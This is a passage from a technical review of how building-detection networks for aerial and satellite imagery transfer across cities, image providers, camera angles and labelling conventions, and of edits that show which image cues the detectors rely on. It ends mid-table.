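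The type of neighbourhood affected accuracy much more than the city did. When SegNet trained on districts of large blocks, its F1 score on such districts was 0.81 in familiar cities and 0.77 in unseen ones. When it trained on sparse detached houses, its scores on the block districts were 0.61 and 0.55. Changing the type of building lowered the score by about 0.20, compared with about 0.05 for changing the city. A detector trained in one city could therefore do better on a similar district in a new city than on an unfamiliar type of district in the city where it was trained.

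Transfer was also much worse when the images came from another dataset. SegNet scored 0.43 on the Inria images, compared with 0.61 for a version trained on them. It also scored 0.43 on aerial images of two German towns with pixels 5 to 9 centimetres wide, compared with 0.84 for the locally trained version. Mask R-CNN did better on both datasets than its locally trained versions, but those scored below 0.50, so they are a weak basis for comparison. The good results across cities and continents came from images of one kind.

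### Estimating how much ground buildings cover

A model can sometimes estimate how much of an area is built up without being able to outline the buildings. In *Building Coverage Estimation with Low-resolution Remote Sensing Imagery*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) trained a network to estimate building coverage from Sentinel images of Africa with pixels 10 metres wide. For each square of 50 × 50 pixels, the network estimates how many pixels contain buildings.

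The researchers measured its performance by R², the share of the variation between squares that the estimates explain. In Rwanda, the paper's table gives an R² of 0.938 for a model trained there and 0.844 for one trained on the rest of Africa, while its text gives 0.971 and 0.962. The average error rose by half, from 28 pixels to 42, or from 1.1% to 1.7% of the ground, though this is a small change for someone who wants to know roughly how built-up an area is. With the test country excluded from training, R² was 0.915 in Kenya and only 0.568 in Uganda. Neither country had a locally trained model for comparison, so the Ugandan result could mean either that buildings there are harder to detect or that the model lost accuracy because it was trained elsewhere.

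Liu and colleagues also tested an African-trained model on one 4-kilometre tile each from Brazil, Peru and Mexico, where R² was 0.968, 0.798 and 0.707 respectively. The estimate of total coverage for the Mexican tile was still wrong by only 0.36 percentage points, because overestimates in some squares cancelled underestimates in others. A detector that marks a lake as buildings and misses a suburb of equal size would also get the total right, so an accurate estimate of total coverage in a new country is weak evidence that a model recognises buildings.

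In *GeoFormer* (2026), a similar model estimated building coverage in Suwon, South Korea, after training on denser, high-rise city centres elsewhere. Its typical error was 0.126 on a scale from 0 to 1, measured on a selected 63% of the Suwon test set.

### Deserts, cities and camps across Africa

Liu and colleagues took their training labels from Open Buildings, so a detector had produced the labels. Sirko and colleagues tested that detector in 47 regions of Africa, chosen to include villages, towns, cities and settlements for displaced people. They published the regional results as precision-recall curves.

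The detector did poorly in some regions, including Timbuktu, where roofs blend into the sand. Its score in Cairo was low partly because it tended to split large buildings into several pieces, and a building counts as missed if no single piece overlaps enough with the whole.

The training images came from all over Africa, so these low scores aren't transfer losses. Because the images were concentrated in the east and west of the continent, they may have included few desert towns. But Timbuktu's roofs contrast little with the ground, which would make the city hard even for a detector trained there.

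### A French model in Romania

Iași, a large city in north-eastern Romania, had no complete open map of its buildings. In *From Orthophotos to Building Footprints over a decade* (2026), Crenganis, Loghin and colleagues applied FLAIR-HUB, without further training, to aerial images of the city from 2011 and 2024. FLAIR-HUB is a land-cover model that the French mapping agency had trained on data from France.

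The team resampled the sharp 2024 images to 20-centimetre pixels, the size used in the model's training. The model mapped 34,454 buildings. In four test neighbourhoods, 1.95% of its detections were not buildings, and it missed 2.39% of the real buildings. The false detections included tree canopies, artificial sports pitches and empty swimming pools, whose pale concrete looks like a flat roof.

These error rates are probably too low, because the team made the reference map by correcting the model's own output by hand, deleting false buildings and adding missing ones. A person doing this is likely to accept plausible outlines and miss some of the buildings the model missed. Among buildings that the team could match one to one, 60% had practically the same outline in the model's output and the reference map. Two people tracing the same roofs independently would rarely agree so closely.

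The error rates are also a poor measure of how accurately the detector captures buildings' shapes. They were calculated with a matching method that lets one detected outline correspond to several real buildings, so a row of terraced houses merged into one outline doesn't count as an omission. When the team compared outlines matched in this way, only 54% were similar.

The 2011 images had pixels 50 centimetres wide and were heavily compressed. The model's maps were so noisy that the team didn't score them. Many of the same buildings were standing in both years, so the poor result on the 2011 images can't mean that the model was unable to recognise Romanian buildings.

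### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears once the tests are side by side with their reference scores.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Measure | Score | Score with local training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maggiori and colleagues | five cities | five other cities | IoU | 59.3% | none |
| *The P3 Dataset* | Christchurch | P3 | IoU | 65.3% | 69.5% |
| Xia and colleagues, SegFormer | 73 regions | 24 other regions | building IoU | 75.8% | 79.8% |
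| Sakeena and colleagues, SegNet | eight North American cities | Europe | F1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Sakeena and colleagues, SegNet | 16 European cities | North America | F1 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Sakeena and colleagues, SegNet | their own images | finer images of two German towns | F1 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Liu and colleagues | Africa without Rwanda | Rwanda | R² for coverage | 0.844 | 0.938 |
| Crenganis and colleagues | France | Iași, 2024 | false and missed buildings | 1.95% and 2.39% | none |

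Much of the variation in these results comes from how performance was measured. The Christchurch model scored 29 points below its home score but four points below a model trained on P3. The Iași and Rwanda results look excellent partly because counting buildings and estimating coverage penalise errors less than comparing outlines pixel by pixel.

Similarity of imagery seems to matter more than distance. SegNet performed as well or nearly as well on the other side of the Atlantic but did badly on finer images of German towns, and the French model worked in Iași only on images like those it had trained on. But differences in colour and sharpness can't be the whole explanation. *PCFootprint* (2026) also reports worse performance in geographically separate regions, and it uses aerial laser scans, which record the shape of the ground and buildings.

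Newer models may also depend less on familiar imagery. In *UniFlow-RS*, He, Liao and colleagues (2026) took a pretrained image generator and trained it on 13 datasets for six mapping tasks. They report that, without further training, the model transfers well to unseen datasets and to false-colour images that include near-infrared light and look very different from ordinary photographs. Huang and colleagues trained UniBuild on 12 datasets and report that it also generalises well to unseen kinds of imagery.

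The effect of the number of training cities is harder to assess, because collections with more cities usually also have more images and more varied cameras. In the Washington test, the model trained on 97 regions did far better than the one trained on three, which suggests that variety helps. But the model trained only in Christchurch reached 94% of its reference score on P3, while SegFormer, trained on 73 regions, reached 95% of its own. Because the two tests used different target places and networks, these percentages don't show that training on one city works as well as training on 73 regions, but they make it unlikely that a detector trained in a single city is always useless elsewhere.

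## Separating the effects of geography, imagery and labels

The detector trained only in Christchurch transferred fairly well, but Weir and colleagues report a case where transfer failed almost completely. They trained one detector on satellite images of Atlanta and another on images of Las Vegas, then tested each in both cities. The scores are F1, counted by building.

| Trained in | Tested in Atlanta | Tested in Las Vegas |
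|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Las Vegas | 0.00 | 0.62 |

The two home scores are similar, so neither city is much harder than the other, and nearly all of the drop is transfer loss. Other things changed along with the city, so this loss may not be purely the failure to generalise to new geography that the researchers take it to be.

The Atlanta images came from the WorldView-2 satellite in December 2009 and were resampled to 50-centimetre pixels. According to *SpaceNet* (Van Etten, Lindenbaum and Bacastow, 2018), the Las Vegas images came from a different satellite, WorldView-3, in October 2015 and have 30-centimetre pixels. The researchers mention matching the pixel intensities and the colour channel order. If they kept the 30-centimetre pixels in the test, a house 15 metres wide was 50 pixels across in the Las Vegas images, compared with 30 in the Atlanta images. Training included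 random zooming, but only by up to 25%, much less than this 67% difference. The network also had no pretraining on other images, so it learned all its filters from a single set of images.

Counting by building may also exaggerate the failure, because a detector that joined neighbouring houses, or marked only a third of each roof, would score close to zero.

Las Vegas isn't a hard city for detectors in general. The winning entry in a competition that Van Etten and colleagues describe had an F1 score of 0.89 there, compared with 0.54 in Khartoum. Detectors trained elsewhere can also find its buildings. In *Randomized Histogram Matching*, Yaras, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a detector on the five labelled Inria cities, and it had a pixel IoU of 0.684 in Las Vegas without any adaptation. Both sets of images had 30-centimetre pixels. Pixel IoU is a more lenient measure than F1 by building,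 but the result makes it unlikely that unfamiliar buildings alone reduced the Atlanta detector's score to 0.01. Repeating the test with the Las Vegas images rescaled to 50 centimetres would show how much of the failure came from pixel size.

### Resolution and camera angle in Atlanta

The main experiment in the same paper has much better controls. A satellite took 27 pictures of the same area around Atlanta within five minutes, so the buildings, season, sensor and sunlight hardly changed. A detector trained on all the angles had an F1 score of 0.62 on views within 25 degrees of vertical, 0.43 on views between 25 and 40 degrees, and 0.22 on views beyond 40 degrees.

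Pixel size changed along with the angle, from 46 centimetres in the most vertical view to 1.67 metres in the most slanted. To separate the two effects, Weir and colleagues coarsened every image to 1.67-metre pixels and trained the detector again. Its average score fell only from 0.43 to 0.41. The score on the near-vertical views was still 0.59, whereas it should have dropped towards 0.22 if coarse pixels had caused the low scores at steep angles.

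The detector was retrained on the coarse images, so this control shows only that those images contain enough information to find buildings. It doesn't test whether a detector trained at one pixel size will work at another. A difference in pixel size could therefore still explain much of the failure in Las Vegas.

The Atlanta images also show that a detector can transfer badly even within one city. A detector trained only on near-vertical views scored 0.59 on such views and 0.04 on the steepest ones. One trained on the steepest views scored 0.27 on them, so 0.32 of the 0.55 drop comes from the steepest views being harder and 0.23 from poor transfer. If the steep images had come from another city, it would have been easy to attribute the drop to the change of city.

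### The same solar panels in two sets of photographs

Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2024), in *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models*, separated the effects of geography and imagery using rooftop solar panels. Their dataset includes 7,686 installations that appear in images from both Google and IGN, the French mapping agency. They trained a network to decide whether an image contains a panel, using Google images reduced to 20-centimetre pixels, and then changed one factor at a time.

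| Test images | What changed | F1 | Panels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 20 cm | nothing | 0.98 | 99% |
| Google, 20 cm, outside France | place | 0.98 | 99% |
| Google, 10 cm | pixel size | 0.89 | 81% |
| IGN, 20 cm | image provider | 0.46 | 32% |

Changing the country made no difference to the score, but changing the image provider halved it. A network trained on IGN images scored 0.88 on them, so about 0.10 of the 0.52 drop is due to the IGN images being harder, and 0.42 is transfer loss. The loss was much smaller in the other direction, with the IGN-trained network scoring 0.91 on Google images, compared with 0.98 for the Google-trained network.

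To find out what the change of provider had disrupted, the researchers used wavelets, which separate an image into details of different sizes. They first compared the two pictures of each place. The network's output tended to change more when the pictures were less similar in coarse content, meaning anything larger than 8 pixels (1.6 metres). The correlation between similarity and output change was −0.41, so differences in coarse content account for about 17% of the variation in output change.

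Kasmi and colleagues also tested a simple classifier that used fixed filters to measure details about two pixels wide. It scored 0.57 on the Google images and 0.59 on the IGN images. They conclude that fine details transfer well between providers but are poor at distinguishing panels from other things. The evidence that fine details transfer well is weak, because answering "panel" for every image would have scored about 0.61, so the classifier had very little skill to lose when the provider changed.

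Their earlier paper, *Can We Reliably Improve the Robustness to Image Acquisition of Remote Sensing* (2023), maps which details affected the network's decision about one panel. The detail that mattered most in the Google image was no longer visible in the IGN image. Other details were visible in both images but influenced the decision only in the Google one. This is a single example, but it suggests that a network can stop using a feature that is still visible.

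When the researchers blurred the training images, the new network found 98% of the panels in the IGN images, up from about 30%, but it also reported panels in 51% of the images that had none. Removing fine detail during training therefore made the network much less likely to miss panels, but not much better at telling them from other things.

The absence of a geographic effect probably doesn't carry over to buildings. Solar panels are factory products that look much the same on both sides of a border, but houses vary more. The researchers also think they underestimated the effect of geography even for panels, because all their foreign images came from places near France.

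The effect of the provider is more likely to carry over, though it may be larger or smaller. Panels are small, so a change in image sharpness may affect their detection more than that of warehouses. The effect of a new sensor also depends on the task. In *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025), switching from Sentinel-2 images to images from another satellite, Kanyini, made a model much worse at detecting clouds but slightly better at mapping floods.

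### Changing one thing at a time

Four comparisons can do for buildings what the solar panel experiment did.

Comparing different images of the same place isolates the effects of the camera, the season and the processing. Processing alone can matter. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop on the Retrievability Gap*, developed a way of combining a satellite's sharp grey image with its coarser colour image. In each of four cities, segmentation networks did better on the combined image than on the image supplier's own version of the same raw data. The choice of colour bands matters too. In *GeoDINO* (2026), a network's features for two German towns, Potsdam and Vaihingen, overlapped more when the Potsdam images used infrared, red and green, as the Vaihingen images do, instead of ordinary colours.

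However, *FlowEO* (2025) points out that floods, fires, clouds and harvests can change what is visible in two pictures of the same place taken on different dates. For buildings, it is worth removing any tile where construction or demolition took place between the two pictures.

Testing the detector on images of a different city from the same sensor is meant to isolate the effect of the buildings and their surroundings. Haze and the time of day can still give images of the two cities very different colours, so the researcher should also compare their colour distributions.

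Two teams label the same tiles, and the researcher scores the same detections against both sets of labels, so any difference in score comes from the labels.

Testing the detector on the same type of building in different settings separates the effect of unfamiliar surroundings from that of unfamiliar buildings. For example, the detector could be tested on similar detached houses among lawns and on bare desert soil.

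The table shows invented results for a detector trained in city A. For each test, the reference is a detector of the same design trained on the kind of images and labels used in that test.

| Test | IoU | Reference IoU | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A, nothing changed | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |
| City A, another image provider | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| City A, another team's labels | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
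| City B, same provider and labelling team | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Only the districts of B with houses like those in A | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| City B, another provider and another team's labels | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

Changing the provider lowers the score by 0.21 even in city A, while changing the city lowers it by only 0.06. The last row alone therefore doesn't show that the detector learned little beyond the appearance of city A. Where B's houses resemble A's, the drop from changing the city is just 0.02, so unfamiliar buildings seem to matter more than unfamiliar surroundings.

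The losses from changing the provider, the labels and the city separately add up to 0.34, but the loss from changing all three together is 0.39. Effects like these often don't add up, because one change can make the effect of another worse. In Atlanta, for example, the steepest camera angles lowered F1 by 0.28 in industrial areas and by 0.41 in dense residential ones. If time is short, the most useful design is probably to test two cities with images from two providers each, because it measures the effects of both city and provider and shows whether they interact.

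### Cheap corrections as diagnoses

Often only one set of images exists for the target city. The researcher can then correct one property at a time, without training on that city's labels, and see whether the score recovers. If it recovers while the detector's weights stay the same, the detector already had features that work in the target city, and only their calibration was wrong.

The threshold is the easiest thing to change. The solar panel network missed 68% of the panels in the IGN images but gave few false alarms, as would happen if the threshold were too high. Lowering it would show whether the network still scored panels higher than other things.

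Rescaling is nearly as easy, and the solar panel results include an example. The network scored 0.89 on Google images with 10-centimetre pixels and 0.98 on the same images resampled to 20-centimetre pixels, the size used in training. It did not have to learn new features to reach the higher score.

#### Matching colours

Histogram matching replaces each pixel's value with the value that has the same rank in another set of images. If 30% of the pixels in the target city are darker than 110, and 30% of those in the source city are darker than 80, a value of 110 in the target city becomes 80. The source city's images can also be matched to the target city's.

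Yaras and colleagues trained detectors on the recoloured source images. They also tried a randomised version, which matches each training image to a new, randomly chosen target image every time it is used. They chose the pairs of cities at random, but required the two cities in each pair to come from different datasets. The scores are IoU.

| Trained in → tested in | No correction | Histogram matching | Randomised matching |
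|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna → Las Vegas | 0.342 | 0.558 | 0.627 |
| Las Vegas → Vienna | 0.503 | 0.527 | 0.584 |
| Shanghai → West Tyrol | 0.398 | 0.501 | 0.557 |
| West Tyrol → Shanghai | 0.416 | 0.317 | 0.398 |

Colour seems to explain much of the drop in score between Vienna and Las Vegas. But in Shanghai, all eight matching methods the researchers tried lowered the score of the detector trained in West Tyrol. Shanghai's buildings may be too different from those of an Alpine region, or matching may have distorted the colours.

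For *ColorMapGAN* (2019), Tasar, Happy and colleagues chose pairs of cities with similar buildings, photographed by the same satellites, but with very different image colours, so colour was likely to be the main problem. A network trained in Villach, Austria, had a building IoU of only 5.8% in Bad Ischl, another Austrian town. The researchers then trained a second network to recolour the Villach images to resemble those of Bad Ischl without changing any shapes. After further training on the recoloured images, the first network's IoU in Bad Ischl rose to 49.2%. Between the French towns of Béziers and Roanne, the same method raised IoU from 26.1% to 55.6%. A score close to zero in a new city can therefore be mostly due to differences in colour.

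Ordinary histogram matching gave only 6.5% in Bad Ischl and 18.6% in Roanne. It matched the colours of each town as a whole, which turned some grey roofs cyan. A researcher who had tried only this method would have wrongly concluded that colour wasn't the problem. The learned method isn't reliable either. On the four city pairs that Yaras and colleagues tested, it averaged 0.412, compared with 0.415 without correction.

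Both teams trained their detectors on the recoloured images. Their results show that a detector can learn enough from one city's buildings to work in another, but not that the original detector had already learned enough. Recolouring the target images and leaving the detector unchanged, as Mnih did with his road detector in Buffalo, is a cleaner test of what the original detector learned.

#### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

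Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the responses of each filter in a standard range. If *x* is a filter's response, the layer computes

(*x* − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that filter's responses in the training images. (It then applies a learned scale and offset.)

Suppose a filter that responds to roof edges has μ = 2 and σ = 1 in the source city, and a strong edge gives a response of 4. The normalised value is (4 − 2)/1 = 2. Haze in the target city halves every response, so the same edge gives 2 and a normalised value of 0, which the later layers treat as an average patch of ground. If the researcher recomputes the statistics from unlabelled target images, μ becomes 1 and σ becomes 0.5, which returns the normalised value to (2 − 1)/0.5 = 2.

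*Unsupervised BatchNorm Adaptation (UBNA)* (2020) adapted batch-normalisation statistics to the target images, which improved the labelling of real street scenes by networks trained on computer-generated ones. But in *TTN* (2023), a network trained on one street-scene dataset did worse on others when it took these statistics from the test images, two at a time, possibly because two images are too small a sample. A tile's content can also skew the statistics, since a tile from the middle of Lake Zurich would give the statistics of water. Computing them from many tiles across the whole target city is safer.

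A failed correction is weak evidence that features are missing, since the correction may have been poor. Even after a successful correction, the detector may still rely on local cues that the two cities share, such as orange roofs.

### Misplaced, missing and leaning buildings

Incomplete labels can lower a detector's score even when its detections are correct. If a reference map omits 20 of a city's 100 buildings, and a detector finds 90% of both the mapped and the unmapped ones with no false detections, 18 of its 90 correct detections count as errors. Its measured precision is then 0.80 instead of 1, and its F1 score is 0.85 instead of 0.95. A researcher can estimate this effect by inspecting a random sample of the detections counted as errors and recording how many are really buildings.

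If outlines are misplaced, the researcher can slide the whole reference map a few pixels in each direction and recalculate the score each time. If the score peaks at the same nonzero shift in every tile, the map is misaligned with the images, and moving it by that amount corrects the problem. This wouldn't have worked for the OpenStreetMap labels of Forez, because neighbouring outlines were displaced in different directions.

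Slanted views also separate a building's roof from its footprint. From 45 degrees, a roof 5 metres high appears about 5 metres away from its footprint, or 10 pixels in the resampled Atlanta images. Most buildings in that dataset are less than about 25 pixels across, so a 10-pixel shift takes most of them below the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. The Atlanta labellers drew the footprints on the most vertical image, and the researchers used them to score every view. Even a perfect outline of the visible roof could therefore count as a miss. This may be part of why the detector trained on near-vertical views scored only 0.04 on the steepest ones, since its training images showed little of this shift.

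Whether a test scores roofs or footprints can change which detector seems better. *LoDEOT* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that outlines each roof and then predicts how far to move the outline to get the footprint. On BONAI, a dataset of slanted images, its average precision was 54.9% for roofs and 54.6% for footprints. An older detector, Cascade LOFT, was better at roofs, with 63.3%, but worse at footprints, with 47.0%.

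The LoDEOT detector trained on BONAI scored 35.7% for roofs and 31.2% for footprints in Huizhou, a Chinese city held out of training. Most of the drop appears in the roof score, so errors in moving the roof outlines to the footprints explain only a few points of it.

Labels made under one city's rules can sometimes be converted easily to another's. The SpaceNet labellers outlined each street address separately in Rio de Janeiro, even in rows of adjoining buildings, but *DeepGlobe 2018* (2018) reports that they marked adjoining buildings as one in Las Vegas, Paris, Shanghai and Khartoum. A researcher could merge the touching outlines in Rio's reference map before testing a Paris-trained detector there. Where no such conversion exists, someone can relabel a few dozen tiles from the target city under the source city's rules and score the same detections against both sets of labels.

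## Finding which image features the detector uses

Suppose a detector trained in a city of orange roofs and paved roads misses most buildings in a town of grey roofs and dirt tracks, even after a researcher has corrected the threshold, the image colours and the labels. The low score shows that some rule the detector learned failed in the town, but not whether that rule was about roofs or roads. A high score can be just as ambiguous. The detector trained only in Christchurch did almost as well on the P3 images as one trained locally. It may have learned roof outlines, or the two places may just have similar roofing.

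A researcher can tell such rules apart by changing one feature of an image, leaving the rest alone and checking whether the detector's output changes. The original and edited images form the kind of pair that Li and colleagues compare in their definition of a shortcut.

### Editing one feature at a time

Suppose a researcher recolours 200 orange roofs in a shade of grey that also occurs in the source city, so that the new colour is familiar to the detector. The detector finds 90% of the roofs before the change and 40% after. Some of this loss may come from the editing, so the researcher also needs a control, such as recolouring the same roofs in a different orange. If the detector finds 85% of the roofs in the control, about 45 of the 50 percentage points lost come from removing the orange.

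| Edit | Prediction if the detector relies on the feature | Measurement | Possible artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recolour roofs | It misses the recoloured roofs | Recall before and after, compared with a control edit | A rim of the old colour, stronger noise |
| Remove shadows | It misses more buildings, mainly those that resemble the ground | Recall, by contrast between roof and ground | Smears or pale patches where the shadow was |
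| Reverse shadows | It misses buildings or shifts their outlines | Recall and displacement of outlines | Two shadows, or roof slopes lit from the wrong side |
| Replace roof texture | It misses roofs whose outline and average colour are unchanged | Recall, compared with swapping in similar roofing | Seams, repeated patterns, blurred edges |
| Shuffle the surroundings | Its scores fall on buildings that haven't changed | Average score inside each building outline | Straight block edges that resemble walls |
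| Paste buildings into unfamiliar settings | It misses a building that it found in the original place | Recall on the same buildings in both places | Mismatched light, sharpness or shadows |

Recolouring a roof can change its fine texture as well as its colour. The simplest method multiplies each colour channel by a constant. For example, multiplying red, green and blue by 0.67, 1.33 and 2 turns an average roof colour of (180, 90, 60) into a grey of (120, 120, 120). Doubling the blue values also doubles their noise, and a detector that is sensitive to fine texture might respond to the noise instead of the colour.

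There seem to be few controlled tests of how roof colour affects building detectors. *High-Resolution Building and Road Detection from Sentinel-2* (2023) notes that its model can be sensitive to roof colour, and shows an example in which the model assigns higher confidence to lighter roofs. But the light and dark roofs belong to different buildings, so size or material could also explain the difference.

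Shadows alone can be enough to find some buildings. Maniyar and colleagues describe an older method, with hand-written rules, that located rectangular buildings by searching for rectangular shadows. To test whether a trained detector also uses shadows, a researcher could adapt the method in *ShadowCast* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which adds artificial shadows to training images. The program shifts the outlines of buildings and trees by 8 pixels in each of eight directions and assumes the real shadows fall in the direction where the ground is darkest. It then shifts the outlines by 5 to 30 pixels in roughly that direction and multiplies the brightness there by 0.5 to 0.8. For a test, the program could cast the shadows in the opposite direction.

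Yoon and colleagues warn that dark asphalt or water can bias the estimated direction. Small buildings are also a problem, because if the program shifts the outline of a 20-pixel-wide house by 30 pixels, it leaves a sunlit gap of 10 pixels between the house and its shadow. Reversing the shadow convincingly also requires removing the real one, which can alter the ground around it.

Rotating the whole image by 180 degrees reverses the shadows without any of these artefacts. The test is uninformative if the detector was trained on rotated copies, as many are. It also shows only whether the direction of shadows matters, not whether the detector needs shadows at all.

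Image generators can make more complicated edits from a written request. In *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?* (2026), an edit of an urban scene is valid if the place stays the same, the main change is near the intended spot, and the result is physically plausible. The criteria allow small drifts in tone and resampled texture. Allowing these would be risky when testing a building detector, because the detector may rely on tone and texture.

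### Moving buildings to new surroundings

The most thorough test of whether models rely on surroundings in overhead images comes from a related task, building damage assessment. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines nine models that rate how badly a disaster has damaged each building. Damage tends to cluster, so a model can score well by using a building's surroundings instead of the building itself.

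The researchers tested seven of the models by cutting out intact buildings, each with a rim four pixels wide, and pasting them onto vacant ground among heavily damaged ones. In disasters other than floods, the models classified 73% to 87% of the moved buildings as damaged. When the researchers moved damaged buildings among intact ones, the models classified only 11% to 23% of the moved buildings as damaged.

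A visible seam from the pasting might look like damage, but that wouldn't explain why the models classified damaged buildings as intact after the move. A separate classifier, given only the building and its rim, classified 90% to 91% of the moved damaged buildings as damaged, and only 4% to 5% of the moved intact ones, so the moved images still contained evidence of the building's condition. When the researchers removed the building and left its damaged surroundings, the original models still classified 56% to 89% of the empty sites as damaged.

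All nine models missed a third to a half of the real damaged buildings among intact ones, but the reason would have been unclear without the edits. The surroundings explain only part of these misses, because even the classifier that saw only the building missed 38% to 46% of isolated destroyed buildings, six to seven times its miss rate for destroyed buildings in similarly damaged areas. Isolated destroyed buildings are rare in the training data and may also look different.

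Pasted images can also give a false impression of success. Guo and colleagues retrained a classifier on images containing pasted damaged buildings, and it then found 88% of the pasted buildings in a similar test set. But on real buildings that differed from their neighbours, its average accuracy across the damaged and intact classes was 0.669 before retraining and 0.666 after. The classifier had learned to find pasted buildings, so a pasting test is more informative for a detector that has never trained on pasted images.

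Finding buildings is a different task from judging damage, and the closest test of detection uses everyday photographs. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) placed objects on new natural backgrounds and ran five detectors on the results. Missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, while false detections fell by 33% to 61%. They found the same pattern in unedited photographs when they ranked objects by how typical their surroundings were, so pasting can't be the whole explanation.

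If building detectors behave in the same way, one trained in a dense city would tend to miss isolated farmhouses rather than mark empty fields as buildings. The Lake Zurich error was a false detection, which an unfamiliar setting that suppresses detections doesn't explain well.

### Things that look like buildings

A look-alike has some of the features of a building but not others, so it can separate rules without any editing.

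| Look-alike | Features it often shares with buildings | Features it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Water with sun glint | Brightness, smooth surface | Height, shadow, straight edges |
| Car park | Colour, straight edges, nearby roads | Height, shadow |
| Greenhouse | Height, shadow, straight edges | Ordinary roofing |
| Rock outcrop | Colour, height, shadow | Straight edges, nearby roads |

The test measures what share of each kind of look-alike the detector marks as buildings, and compares it with the share for ordinary ground nearby. For example, a detector that marks 60% of car parks and 5% of rock outcrops probably depends more on straight edges or roads than on shadows. Look-alikes differ from buildings in several ways at once, so a useful second step is to edit one feature, such as by darkening glinting water that the detector has marked, and check whether the detector still marks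 it.

*A Pipeline and NIR-Enhanced Dataset for Parking Lot Segmentation* (2024) reports that models trained to find car parks often mistake parts of roofs for car parks, because the two have similar colours and shapes. The team corrected this by subtracting known building footprints from the output. For a global building map, *GlobalBuildingAtlas* (2025) similarly removed outlines far from the built-up land on another map, because false buildings could appear over cloud, snow, water and forest. Such filters improve the published map but remove the errors that would show what the network learned, so a look-alike test should use the detector's raw output.

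The test also needs a clear rule about what counts as a building. In the Warsaw study, Romaszewski and colleagues took their training labels from an official building map, then added greenhouses, parking shelters and glass noise barriers to the test labels. A detector that marks one of those greenhouses is scored as correct in the test, although it would have been scored as wrong under the training labels.

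Some misleading cues come from how images are prepared rather than from the landscape. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) cites work in which networks that outline structures in medical images relied on padding, cropping and annotation marks. Similarly, black image borders led Sirko and colleagues' detector to miss buildings. Adding such a border to an ordinary tile would be an easy way to test for this problem.

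### Texture and shape in image networks

Researchers have debated how much image networks rely on shape since a 2019 experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as the shape of a boat with the texture of a chair. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, tended to name the texture, while people tended to name the shape. A building detector with the same tendency would respond to the texture of roofing material, although most people would expect a detector that has learned the category of buildings to use their shape.

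Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the experiment's design made this result more likely. The textures included colour and pieces of contour, and they filled the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, removed colour, or cut the image into a grid and shuffled the squares. A 3 × 3 grid disrupts an object's overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up its parts. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained.

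| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

The basic network depended most on small pieces of shape, such as the parts of an object. The same architecture did far better after modern training, so the architecture doesn't determine this dependence. The figures are approximate because the smoothing removed only about half of the measured texture and the shuffling created artificial edges between squares.

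The same team also trained networks on five collections of aerial and satellite images. Smoothing the texture reduced their accuracy much more than it did for networks trained on everyday photographs, while shuffling reduced it less. Removing colour also caused a noticeable drop. But these networks classified whole scenes, such as farmland or residential areas, which have a characteristic texture and no particular outline. A building detector may depend more on shape, because a single building has an outline.

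In *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, Mütze and Grabowsky (2024) studied networks that label every pixel, as most building detectors do. They trained separate networks on images that contained only some of the shape, texture and colour cues. Neither texture nor shape clearly dominated, and networks trained on shape and colour without texture worked surprisingly well. This shows what a network can learn when other cues are missing, but a network trained on ordinary images has all of them and may still rely on texture.

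To adapt the shuffling test to a building detector, the researcher would have to rearrange the reference mask in the same way as the image, because moving a square also moves the roofs inside it. The size of the squares determines what the test measures. Squares of 5 metres would break up the outline of almost every house, while squares of 100 metres would leave most houses whole and change mainly what surrounds them.

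### Whether learned geometry transfers better

If colour and texture vary between places more than shape does, a detector that works from measured heights should transfer well. *PCFootprint* looks like a natural test of this because its data come from aerial laser scans. The researchers trained most of their networks on the Estonian mainland and tested them there and on two islands. The scores are average precision, which counts buildings and averages over looser and stricter overlap requirements.

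| Network | Mainland | Islands |
|---|---|---|
| MFNet | 49.8% | 33.2% |
| SAMPolyBuild | 47.6% | 44.7% |
| P2PFormer | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| D2LS | 22.9% | 24.3% |
| SegEarth-OV3, no training on these data | 8.2% | 1.5% |

Most of the networks did worse on the islands, but differences in colour or sharpness, rather than shape, could explain the losses. To use networks designed for photographs, the researchers turned the laser points into flat images and kept the colour recorded with each point, so the networks didn't work from geometry alone.

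The islands may also be harder. They have more small buildings, and SegEarth-OV3 lost most of its score there even though it had never trained on the mainland. Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain MFNet's drop of 16.6 points, since SAMPolyBuild lost only 2.9 on the same tiles. The researchers suggest that networks that predict outlines directly, like SAMPolyBuild, transfer better than those that label pixels. D2LS is an exception, since it labels pixels and did slightly better on the islands.

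In *RESDEPTH*, Stucker and Schindler (2021) examine learned geometry more closely. Their network corrects a rough height map made from overlapping satellite images, using two of those images as additional input. They trained it on parts of either Berlin or Zurich and tested it in both cities. The table gives the average height error at building pixels, in metres.

| Test area | Before correction | Trained elsewhere in the same city | Trained in the other city |
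|---|---|---|---|
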